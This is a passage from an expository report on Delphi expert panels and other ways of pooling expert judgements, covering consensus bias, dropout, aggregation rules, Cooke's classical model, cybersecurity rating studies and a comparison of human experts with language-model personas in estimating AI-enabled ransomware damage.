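Sackman thought that Delphi panels reach consensus in the same way as participants in an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to move. People who judged the movement alone gave very different answers, but groups of two or three soon agreed on a figure after hearing one another's estimates. The comparison is unfair to panels that know something about their subject, since Sherif's participants had no relevant knowledge to draw on. It fits better when panels are asked about distant and unprecedented attacks.

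These experiments show that a panel can converge on a figure with no information behind it. They do not prove that anyone gave in to pressure, since people may have treated the feedback as evidence. Researchers sometimes overlook this kind of convergence. *Development and consensus-based validation of a comprehensive population survey instrument*, a three-round study on how well towns are prepared for crises, reports that the average interquartile range fell from 1.60 to 0.77. It treats this as evidence of "genuine opinion stabilization rather than social compliance", but compliance would have narrowed the range too.

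Honest feedback can also move opinion a long way on particular items. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) analysed five Delphi studies in which 628 mental health professionals judged which of about 170 aspects of daily functioning matter in treating schizophrenia. The experts saw what percentage of their panel had called each item relevant, and then answered again. They changed only 11 per cent of their answers, but items with at least 75 per cent support usually gained more, while those with less support usually lost some.

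The averages that Barrios and colleagues report imply that, when an item had at least 75 per cent support, experts who had rejected it changed their minds about 46 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for those who had endorsed it. The researchers found no effect of age, profession or experience on who changed.

The instructions may explain why support fell for an item that started at, say, 60 per cent. The facilitators had asked for as short a list as possible, so an expert who learned that four in ten colleagues thought an item irrelevant had a reason to drop it. The study also had no control group that answered again without feedback. Still, a panel that sorts threats into "critical" and "not critical" might end with a clearer division than its first answers justify.

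Dalkey hoped to weaken the pull of the median by telling panellists only where their own answer ranked in the group. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tested this with 20 general knowledge questions and found no improvement over showing the median and quartiles. When they added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, people changed more answers and their accuracy rose significantly. In a panel on ransomware, the facilitator could add the number of attacks that the police recorded last year. Written reasons also have some support as a remedy, since they led to fewer but better revisions in Rowe and Wright's experiment.

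The interval between rounds may also matter. OBrien cites two studies in which convergence weakened as more time passed. Fish et al., who study surveys for choosing what medical trials should measure, recommend reporting the timing of the rounds and the format of the feedback, since either could affect the answers.

Some panellists keep an opinion despite good evidence against it, a tendency called belief perseverance. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* (2016) covers this bias and the bandwagon effect, the pull of a popular opinion. A facilitator who sees only numbers cannot tell a stubborn panellist from a well-informed one.

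### Questions that anchor and frame

By choosing the rating scale, the facilitator influences the answers before any feedback is given. Scheibe and colleagues describe a study in which people acted as judges and sentenced imaginary criminals. Those who considered themselves relatively harsh gave average sentences of four years on a scale from 1 to 5, and 21 years on a scale from 1 to 25. They seem to have picked a position on the scale rather than a number of years. Security experts who consider an attack "fairly serious" might do the same with a scale of financial losses, and their average would then depend on the upper limit the facilitator chose.

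Scheibe and colleagues propose abstract scales, without units such as years or dollars. Such scales avoid suggesting a range, but the ratings can't be checked against events. For quantities that someone will eventually count, it is better to ask for a number without offering a scale.

Some Delphi questions combine several claims. In slides on how to manipulate a Delphi study, Steinmüller, of the foresight company Z_punkt, gives the example that Germans will be much healthier in 2030 because a basic income will let them eat well. Someone who expects better health but doubts the reason has no good way to answer. A security question might combine claims in the same way by stating that ransomware will decline because insurers will stop paying ransoms. If 80 per cent of a panel agreed, it would be unclear which part of the statement they believed.

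The wording of questions can affect how much experts agree in the first round. Rowe and Wright cite an experiment by Salancik and colleagues in which consensus was greatest for questions of medium length. Short questions leave more room for interpretation, while long ones can overload people or push them toward a particular answer.

Sackman, a panellist in a study of home communication services, timed himself answering 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. At that speed, panellists have little time to question a figure or an assumption in the wording.

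The usual remedy is to test the questions carefully. Sackman quotes Thompson, who ran a Delphi study on drug abuse and found that the hardest part was writing questions that everyone would interpret the same way, and that this would require a lot of testing. A facilitator can measure the effect of wording by giving two versions of a question to random halves of the panel and comparing the first-round medians. This works just as well in a single survey, but in a Delphi study, first-round comments can also reveal a misunderstanding before people give their final answers.

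### Wishful answers

People tend to think the things they want are likely. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants systematically gave higher probabilities to desirable developments, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones, than to neutral ones. The bias decreased over the rounds but did not always disappear.

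When panellists want different outcomes, feedback can show them that others see the future differently, and averaging cancels some of the errors. When they all want the same outcome, the median itself is biased, so moving toward it does not help. Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions may suffer most in this case. It is the normal case in security, where nearly everyone on the panel hopes the attack will not happen. A Delphi study may therefore reduce this bias less for threats than for new technologies that some experts welcome and others fear.

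Researchers have proposed a way to estimate desirability bias after a Delphi study ends. It can warn a sponsor that panellists gave higher probabilities to developments they want, but bias is not the only possible explanation. An engineer may consider a defence desirable because it works, and expect its wide adoption for the same reason. A single survey can include the same check if it asks how desirable each development is.

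### Overconfidence

Feedback can make panellists more confident without making them more accurate, as happened to Tolon's participants and to the Zurich students studied by Lorenz and colleagues. But people are often overconfident before any feedback, so overconfidence affects single surveys too.

One remedy for overconfidence, asking people how many of their answers are right overall, has worked in an experiment. Sniezek and Buckley, whom Rowe and Wright cite, gave students general knowledge questions with two possible answers. The students overestimated the probability that individual answers were right, but they accurately estimated how many they had got right in total.

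A facilitator could use this with a list of threats. Suppose an expert gives probabilities for 30 kinds of attack that add up to 12, but expects only five of the 30 to occur next year. The facilitator would point out the mismatch and let the expert revise. The second number may also be wrong, though, because the expert is predicting future events, whereas the students were counting answers they had just given.

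### Who leaves and who was invited

Dropout can create a consensus without anyone changing their mind. If 14 of 20 experts call a threat critical, the share is 70 per cent. If three of the six who disagree then leave the study, the share rises to 82 per cent and passes a 75 per cent consensus threshold.

Panels can lose many members. OBrien mentions one study that lost about 80 per cent of its panel and two with return rates of about 30 per cent. The studies that Barrios and colleagues analysed began with 777 people and lost 19 per cent of them, including 14 per cent of the psychiatrists and 37 per cent of the social workers. In a mixed panel, this difference would have shifted the average toward the psychiatrists' views.

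It is uncertain whether dissenters are more likely to leave a panel. Linstone and Turoff thought they were when facilitators ignored the dissenters' arguments. Rowe and Wright treat it as an open question, since accuracy would improve if the worst panellists left, but the people who leave may simply be the busiest. A facilitator can check by comparing the first-round answers of panellists who left with those of panellists who stayed, and by recalculating the first-round average for only the people who finished.

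Keeping people in the study is harder. It is unclear whether shorter questionnaires help, because one study in OBrien's review reported that panellists disliked long ones, but another found higher return rates for longer questionnaires. Barrios's experts received three reminders in each round, which may have helped, but there was no comparison group without reminders.

The choice of whom to invite can bias a panel before anyone drops out. Facilitators often start with people they know, and colleagues who trained together may share the same mistakes. Steinmüller's slides on manipulation include the tactic of inviting only experts whose opinions the organiser already knows. OBrien describes a study by Albertson and Cutler in which, without any manipulation, different groups of panellists held different views of the world, and those views were related to how far ahead they placed future developments.

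Other evidence suggests that the choice of panel sometimes matters little. Nehnevajsa asked 900 students and 778 legislators in seven countries how they expected the Cold War to turn out, and most correlations between the groups' answers were above 0.76. Welty repeated a study of 58 experts on technology and American values with 192 engineering students and then 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences. But panels can agree because they share the beliefs of their time, so similar answers do not show that any panel was right. The choice of panel clearly mattered on bioweapons, where answers differed by profession.

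In Linstone and Turoff's book, Dalkey acknowledged that nobody had studied how well anonymity or random selection of experts makes their estimates less dependent on one another. A more modest remedy is to report each subgroup's ratings separately. According to OBrien, Derian and Morize found that people with consistent opinions formed clusters within a panel, and argued that these clusters would be more informative to decision-makers than the overall average. For example, an official might learn that intelligence analysts consider an attack likely while laboratory scientists do not. Researchers can also report subgroups separately after one round, before feedback reduces the differences between them.

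### Different panels, different answers

Even well-chosen panels can disagree with one another. *Conducting Online Expert panels* describes an experiment in which researchers used stratified random sampling to form four comparable panels and followed the same procedure with each. The panels decided which of 11 features belonged in the definition of continuous quality improvement, a management approach common in health care. Each panel chose six to eight features, but all four agreed on only five of the 11, three that they included and two that they left out.

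Kappa among the four panels was 0.36, conventionally considered only fair agreement. It was 0.38 for the two larger panels and 0.24 for the two smaller ones. A sponsor who had paid for only one panel would have received a definite list, with no sign that another panel would have produced a different one.

Chance alone can cause differences like these. Suppose 70 per cent of all specialists consider a threat critical, and the threshold for consensus is 75 per cent. A random panel of 12 will reach the threshold about 49 per cent of the time, and a random panel of 100 about 16 per cent.

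Averaging one round of answers from the same 12 people involves as much chance as Delphi does, but the researcher can estimate how much, because the spread of independent answers shows roughly how far the average would vary from one panel to the next. After feedback, the spread is too small for this. To find out how reproducible the final result is, a Delphi facilitator has to run at least two panels that do not communicate, or use the spread in the first round. Splitting one panel in half would also work, though the members of each half would have fewer people to learn from.

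### Problems particular to security

Security panels also have problems that rarely affect students answering almanac questions. Most of the evidence for them is indirect.

**Shared reports.** Cybersecurity specialists often read the same reports from security companies. If ten panellists have all read that attacks on hospitals doubled last year, their agreement may rest on one company's count. In four laboratory experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* found that people were as confident in a conclusion when many sources repeated one primary source as when the primary sources were independent. The size of this effect in security panels is conjecture. A simple average has the same problem. Delphi feedback could make it worse if panellists mistake ten readings of one report for ten independent opinions, or better if written reasons reveal the common source. Facilitators could therefore ask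 panellists to name the main source for each estimate.

**Secret evidence.** An analyst with a classified report may be unable to explain an unusual answer. Suppose nine experts put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, and a tenth, who has seen the report, says 60. The mean is 15 per cent. If the tenth expert moves halfway toward the median after feedback, the mean falls to 12.5 and the panel loses some of its best information. Using the median would not help, since it is 10 per cent both before and after. Barrios's figures suggest that people who disagree with a large majority often give way, but the studies did not involve secrets, so it is conjecture that an analyst with secret evidence would do the same.

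Secrecy itself is well documented in such studies. For example, Sabra and colleagues withheld the results of their attack scenarios. A sponsor could recruit only people with the necessary clearance, but this would narrow the panel. An agency might also release one fact from the report without its source. There is some reason to expect this to work, because Dalkey and colleagues achieved a gain by adding a relevant fact, though they tested it on general knowledge.

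**Budgets.** Many experts work for agencies, companies or laboratories that receive more money when a threat looks serious. They may exaggerate the threat deliberately or come to see it as important. This is inferred from their incentives and has not been measured in Delphi panels. Such a bias would counteract the wishful thinking that Ecken and colleagues found, since people who hope an attack will not happen tend to give it a low probability. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

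Interests of this kind distort a simple average just as much in the first round. In a second round, panellists who know the group's average can also exaggerate to pull it their way. Scheibe and colleagues considered that their participants might exaggerate in response to the false ratings, but the class moved toward the false mean instead. Asking panellists to declare who funds them, and reporting the average with and without those who have a stake, would at least expose the problem. The median also limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but not the effect of an interest that most of the panel shares.

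Publishing a Delphi forecast can change the events it predicts. If a panel expects attacks on ports, attackers who read the forecast may choose railways instead, or the government may protect the ports because of it. In either case, few attacks on ports would follow, and the panel would look wrong even if its judgement was sound when it made the forecast. We can only guess how often this happens to Delphi forecasts.

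The problem affects any published estimate, including a simple average. A facilitator can reduce it by asking what would happen under stated conditions, for example if ports keep their current defences, and by keeping the most sensitive answers confidential. But a Delphi study gives attackers more time to change their methods before the results appear. The studies that Barrios and colleagues analysed each took around three months, and Olivero's study of combined systems took longer.

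## How good can an aggregate be without a second round?

A researcher who surveys experts only once can improve on a plain average by choosing a better rule for combining the answers, correcting answers that contradict one another, and giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions. None of these methods requires the experts to see one another's answers, so they avoid the drift toward the group that feedback can cause. Studies of a second round should therefore compare it with these methods as well as with the first-round mean.

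### Five probabilities, three averages

Suppose five experts put the chance of an attack on a port within a year at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40 per cent. Three common rules give these results, and the last two columns show what happens if one expert gives a more extreme answer:

| Rule | Result | If the 40% were 90% | If the 1% were 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
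| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7% | 9.2% | 1.5% |

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. To find the geometric mean of odds, the researcher multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The mean makes sense if the sponsor thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, so the probability of an attack is 11.6 per cent. If an attack would cost 100 million dollars, the expected loss is 11.6 million using the mean and 5 million using the median. The expert who said 40 per cent contributes 8 of the 11.6 percentage points, so the mean is a good choice if that expert may have seen a classified report, and a poor one if they misread the question.

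The median is safer if some of the answers may be mistakes or deliberate exaggerations, but it ignores how strongly a well-informed dissenter disagrees. Medians can also be inconsistent with one another. If three analysts divide their suspicion among three suspects as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60 per cent, each suspect has a median of 30 per cent, and the medians add up to 90 per cent instead of 100.

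The geometric mean of odds suits experts whose estimates differ by multiples, as they often do for rare events. It also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after the researcher combines their answers. If a report arrives that is twice as likely to appear when someone is planning an attack as when no one is, each expert's odds double, and so do the pooled odds. The arithmetic mean gives about 18 per cent if the experts update first and about 21 per cent if the researcher updates the mean. However, a single answer close to zero can pull the whole geometric estimate down, and an answer of exactly zero makes it zero.

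As with a consensus threshold, the researcher should choose the rule before seeing the answers. In this example, the choice alone can more than double the estimate.

### Extremizing

An average can be too cautious when experts have different evidence. Suppose two analysts both start out thinking a port attack is 50 per cent likely. One then reads intercepted messages, the other studies shipping records, and each arrives at 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3. If their evidence is independent, together it implies odds of 49 to 9, or 84 per cent. Any of the three averages would still be 70 per cent.

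Extremizing corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50 per cent. With two fully independent analysts, a should be 2. If both had read the same messages, the answer would still be 70 per cent, so a should be 1. Most security panels fall in between, probably nearer to 1 if everyone reads the same company reports.

When researchers extremize estimates for rare attacks, the starting point matters as much as the power a. With a = 1.5, moving the five experts' pooled estimate of 5.7 per cent away from 50 per cent lowers it to 1.5 per cent. But suppose such attacks happen in about 1 per cent of years, and the experts started from that figure. Their evidence then raised the probability to 5.7 per cent, and combining independent evidence should raise it further, to about 13 per cent. A researcher who extremized away from 50 per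 cent would therefore move the estimate in the wrong direction.

Agencies that keep records of their forecasts can estimate the right power from past questions. Intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts have proved too cautious, and researchers removed much of this bias by making the forecasts more extreme. A panel with no known outcomes for its past forecasts has no such record, so its researcher would have to guess the power.

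### Combining ranges

A single probability does not show how uncertain each expert is. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) criticize many established risk assessment methods for reducing uncertainty to such figures. Asking for ranges avoids this, but researchers then have to combine the ranges, and the obvious way to do that works badly.

Suppose one analyst is 90 per cent sure that between 10 and 20 hospitals will report an attack next year, and another is 90 per cent sure that the number will be between 80 and 90. Averaging the lower limits and the upper limits gives a range of 45 to 55, which both analysts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities they assign to each possible number instead gives a range of about 10 to 90, which reflects how little they agree.

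Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, discuss 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015. Averaging the limits of experts' ranges produced ranges so overconfident that a standard statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they were accurate in 18 of the studies. Averaging limits in the last round of a Delphi study has the same weakness, and feedback may already have narrowed the ranges by then.

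### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights make sense if nobody knows which experts are better. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to find out, called the classical model. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the model as treating experts as statistical hypotheses, which data can support or reject.

A study with the classical model has five steps:

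1. The researcher writes the questions of interest, plus about ten test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the researcher does or soon will.
2. Working independently, each expert gives three numbers for every question: a low value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50 per cent chance, and a high value with a 95 per cent chance.
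3. The researcher scores each expert's statistical accuracy (also called calibration) on the test questions.
4. The researcher scores how informative each expert is, meaning how narrow their ranges are.
5. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. The researcher uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

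The accuracy score works as follows. Each expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, and over many questions the truth should fall into them 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. Let pᵢ be these expected shares and sᵢ the shares the researcher observes over N test questions. The gap between the two is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

If the expert's probabilities are right, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability, under that distribution, of a gap at least as large as the one observed. It is close to 1 when the expert's results match the expected shares and close to 0 when they differ by more than chance could plausibly explain.

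The information score uses the same formula but compares the expected shares with the share of the plausible scale that each interval covers. A narrow range scores higher because it concentrates the probability on a small part of the scale.

Suppose two analysts answer ten test questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and their answers typically look like this:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
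| Low, middle and high values | 20, 40, 60 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 0.56 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.003 |

B's ranges are much narrower, but six of the ten true answers fall outside them, when only one should. B's information score is three times A's, yet A gets over 99 per cent of the weight. The method is designed to prevent experts from gaining much weight just by giving narrow ranges. Accuracy scores typically differ between experts by factors of thousands, and information scores by much less.

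### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports on 33 studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, and the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst's.

On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. Its combined score, accuracy multiplied by information, was typically 3.4 times as high. This comparison favors performance weighting because the researchers chose the weights to fit those questions. The ideal test would use the questions of interest, but researchers rarely learn the answers to those.

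Colson and Cooke therefore calculated weights from 80 per cent of each study's test questions and scored the result on the remaining 20 per cent, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Its typical advantage in the combined score fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. The best results came from panels with at least one accurate expert, so the method seems to depend on finding good experts rather than on any feature of the questionnaire.

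On new questions, performance weighting gave ranges that were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting, but only about three quarters as statistically accurate. Its combined score was still higher because the gain from narrower ranges outweighed the loss of accuracy. A company choosing between two routine defences may accept less accuracy in return for narrower ranges. An official preparing for a disaster might prefer wider ones, because the outcome that matters most could fall outside a narrow range.

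Performance weighting also tends to improve median estimates. In an earlier analysis of 62 studies, Eggstaff and colleagues found that the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74 per cent of predictions on new questions.

Other researchers have reported weaker results. Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for weighting, but found none when they later applied it to 40.

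In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) examines such attempts and argues that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert says that a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and another says 20, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts then deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is correctly 50 per cent heads. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combination gives only a 32 per cent chance of tails, the result it has to predict. The same thing happens whichever toss is removed, so the procedure makes a perfect combination look bad.

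The objection is sound, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Cooke invented the method he is defending, and the test he prefers evaluates weighting by the same measures used to set the weights. With ten test questions, that test leaves only two per split to check the weights. The average also hides cases where weighting failed. In a San Diego study, weighting did worse than equal weights at every split, with less than half the combined score when 80 per cent of the questions set the weights. In a study on biological agents, with 12 experts and 12 test questions, weighting did about twice as well as equal weights.

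None of these checks shows that skill on test questions carries over to the questions of interest. Someone who estimates last year's ransomware payments well may still be bad at predicting the first attack on a satellite network. Weighting can also reduce a panel to one person. In 12 of the 33 studies, the best weighted combination was identical to the single best expert. A sponsor who has paid for a varied panel may find it hard to publicly defend relying on one expert, even if that expert is the best.

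### Cybersecurity experts under test

Cybersecurity suits Cooke's classical model better than most security fields do, because researchers can draw test questions from exercises, laboratory experiments and incident data. A group at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm has used the model the most. By 2011, about 300 researchers and professional penetration testers (people hired to break into systems) had fully answered questions on subjects such as denial-of-service attacks and intrusion detection (Holm, 2011). Holm and colleagues used the model to score their performance.

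The questions covered combinations of conditions that no company could easily observe for itself. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* covers 24 scenarios in which attackers try to run their own programs on someone else's machine, 16 against servers and eight against users' computers. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt asked how long a tester would need to find an unknown flaw in a software product under 16 combinations of four security measures. According to the weighted estimates, a tester has at least an even chance of finding a serious flaw within two weeks, whichever measures the developers had taken. In another survey, 49 experts estimated that a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, stops a median of 80 per cent of attacks under the best conditions.

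These figures would help a company decide whether a defence is worth buying, but they are still estimates. In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) could compare some of their estimates with real attacks. They surveyed participants in Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise in which a team of 16 attacked networks defended by six other teams. Before the exercise, 15 participants estimated the chance of a successful attack in eight scenarios that varied the severity of the flaw, the attacker's access, and whether the machine blocked programs from running in the part of memory that holds data.

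During the exercise, the researchers recorded the attacks and compared them with the estimates. They concluded that the experts' advice was generally fairly inaccurate at this level of abstraction, but that weighting the estimates by expertise would probably produce a better model. They could observe only one of the eight scenarios, so the test gives little evidence about the other seven. An expert can also come close to a single observed rate by luck. The participants' expertise also varied. They rated themselves 3.33 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and one claimed no expertise.

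Researchers without test questions have looked for other signs of skill. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014) investigates such signs in cybersecurity and treats weighting experts by calibration as the natural approach where researchers can measure calibration. Companies that hire consultants face the same problem. *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (2012) starts from the view that practitioners have become fairly good at judging in words how serious an organisation's risk is. Turning those words into numbers is harder, and a few test questions would at least show which practitioners' numbers to distrust.

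### How consistently do professionals rate the same weakness?

If experts rate the same flaw very differently, the rating a company gets depends on whom it happens to ask, and averaging several independent ratings should help a lot.

Many organisations rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. Experts score publicly known flaws, and US federal agencies use the scores. Yet as of 2020, researchers had barely tested how often raters make mistakes or how much those mistakes change the score.

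Disagreements between raters could change how urgently a company treats a flaw. Suppose three raters use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to assess a flaw that lets a malicious document take over a computer, and they disagree only about how the attack happens. A rater who thinks the attacker can strike over the network without the victim's help gets a score of 9.8, which counts as critical. One who thinks the victim must first open the document gets 8.8, which counts as high. One who also classes the attack as local, because the document does its damage on the victim's own machine, gets 7.8, which is also high. A company that repairs critical flaws within days and others within a month would repair this one within days based on the first score, but within a month based on either of the others.

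Taking the majority answer to each question and then calculating the score gives 8.8. The mean of the three scores is the same here, but the majority answers also describe the flaw in a way that an engineer can check. Karlzen, Bengtsson and Hallberg, in *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, cite research that supports splitting up the question, because raters find it hard to judge a threat's overall risk and agree more when they judge its probability and severity separately.

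Miller and colleagues' study of 39 experts shows most clearly how much individuals differ. After the same briefing and under exam conditions, the experts ranked ten attacks by how hard each would be to carry out undetected. One attack received every rank from easiest to hardest, and nine of the ten received at least eight different ranks. A government department that consulted only one of these experts could have received very different advice depending on which one it asked.

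Yet the average rankings were stable. Of the 39 individual rankings, 26 correlated above 0.7 with the average ranking of all participants, and only five correlated below 0.3. The participants came from seven professional groups, such as software architects and penetration testers. Agreement within the groups varied widely (Kendall's W between 0.33 and 0.88), but the groups' average rankings were very similar. Averaging the rankings of four to eight people was therefore enough to remove most of the individual variation, without any feedback.

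Comparing people with an average that includes their own answers makes them look more similar than they are. When the researchers averaged six random rankings, one ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the average. The effect is small in a panel of 39 but not in the smaller groups. Nobody carried out the attacks, so the experiment measures consistency, not accuracy. Miller and colleagues point out that the outliers may need training or know something new.

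They also asked for ratings of the individual steps in each attack, such as getting past the antivirus software. For the four members of the most consistent group, they combined each person's step ratings, giving the hardest steps more weight. The combined ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with that person's own ranking of the attacks. If this holds for less consistent groups, a company could collect ratings of common steps once and use them to compare attacks on many systems, without calling the panel back.

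### Correcting and averaging intelligence analysts' judgements

Intelligence agencies usually try to improve judgements by training analysts in structured techniques. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations, rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each one, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, ignoring evidence in favour. An explanation with four pieces of strong supporting evidence and one strong contradiction therefore loses to one with almost no support and only one weak contradiction.

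An experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts compared this technique with simple corrections that a researcher can make afterwards. Half had just learned the technique and had to use it, while the other half worked as they liked. All read about a prisoner who belonged to one of four tribes in an imaginary region. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of the 12 the prisoner had. From this information the researchers calculated correct probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

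The technique did not help. Analysts who used it were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, and those who did not by 21, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups' probabilities also added up to far more than 100 per cent, with an average total of 177 per cent with the technique and 154 without it.

The researchers then adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible so that they added up to 100. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent became 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, which is 61 per cent below the original error. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not improve the average.

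These gains look less impressive next to what an uninformed person could have done. Someone who gave every tribe 25 per cent would have been off by 13.5 points, better than the typical corrected analyst. Someone who copied the tribes' population shares from the question and ignored the evidence about the prisoner would have been off by 9.5 points, almost matching the average of all 50. When the researchers averaged random numbers, error fell by about as much as when they averaged the analysts' answers. Much of the improvement came from removing extreme answers rather than from pooling knowledge.

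But the analysts' average did contain some knowledge. As the researchers averaged more analysts' answers, the resulting ranking of the four tribes came steadily closer to the correct one, which did not happen with random numbers. The task was also artificial, because every analyst had all the relevant information in precise figures. Analysts at work usually hold different pieces of it, so there is more to combine by averaging and there would be more to exchange in a second round. The experiment had no Delphi group, so it can't show whether averaging or a second round would gain more from this.

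Correcting totals by formula costs no expert time at all, and a Delphi facilitator can do it too.

### What each method costs

Suppose 12 experts answer 20 questions about cyberattacks, each question takes three minutes, and later rounds take as long as the first.

| Design | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| One round | 12 |
| One round with ten test questions | 18 |
| Two-round Delphi | 24 |
| One round with 24 experts | 24 |
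| Three-round Delphi | 36 |

These figures are only illustrative. Panellists may answer faster the second time, but they also have to read the feedback. Giving three values per question takes longer than giving one, so the classical model takes more time than the table suggests. Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and much of the work falls on the researcher, who has to find questions that are relevant to the field but whose answers the experts don't already know.

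A single round also finishes sooner and avoids dropout between rounds. An agency that consults the same specialists every year can reuse their test scores, which spreads the extra hours of testing over several studies.

If the correlation between the experts' errors is 0.3, doubling the panel from 12 to 24 reduces the expected squared error by at most about 8 per cent. The same 12 hours would be enough to give the original panel two sets of test questions, which could at least show whether any member deserves extra weight.

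## Can language models take the panel's place?

Experts' time is the main cost of every method described so far. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions in words, costs very little to ask. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to nine cybersecurity experts and to five imaginary experts played by one model. Murray and several colleagues on the paper work at SaferAI, an organisation that tries to quantify the risks of AI.

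### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

The researchers wanted to know how much AI adds to the damage from cybercrime. They modelled nine kinds of attack and consulted the human panel about one, in which a moderately capable criminal group breaks into a small company, steals and locks its files, and demands a ransom. They calculated the expected damage as a product:

damage per year = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per successful attack

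The chance of success is itself the product of the chances for each step, such as getting in and moving through the network.

The experts started from estimates for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help. They then judged how each of ten factors would change if criminals had AI systems at five levels of ability. A task from a benchmark (a standard set of tests for AI) defined each level, and the experts had to imagine a system that could solve that task but nothing harder. Each expert therefore had to give 50 best guesses, along with limits, confidence levels and reasons.

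The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two private rounds. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the project, puts the cost of this one scenario at 10,000 dollars and the time at eight weeks.

The experts varied greatly in how they expressed uncertainty. If everyone has the same information, someone whose answer is far from the group's should also give a wider range. The researchers correlated the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38, so some experts were about as sure when their answers were far from the group's as when they were close. This can be justified, because an expert with private information should give an unusual answer confidently. Murray and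 colleagues also point out that the whole panel could be far from the truth.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of this is arithmetic, because AI can raise a 60 per cent success rate by two thirds at most, but the number of groups could grow tenfold. Some answers also look like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability.

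In the comments on SaferAI's summary, one reader argued for asking experts directly about total yearly damage instead of asking narrow questions. The reader's reasoning was that experts may agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, because multiplying the narrow estimates leaves out important effects, such as more criminals joining in when attacks become profitable. The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and interpret them more consistently, but conceded that they had not compared the two approaches.

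### Five personas of one model

For the simulated panel, Murray and colleagues wrote personas for five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and gave each to a separate copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They instructed each copy to analyze the benchmark task, make a first estimate, check its range and give a final estimate.

The researchers also tried a further round, but it did not noticeably change the quality of the estimates. They therefore used only one round, which made their simulated Delphi study simple aggregation.

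The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. Because the factors multiply, two quantities that are each 70 per cent too low reduce the estimate of total damage to 9 per cent of what it should be (0.3 × 0.3). The human panel expected a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated panel did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

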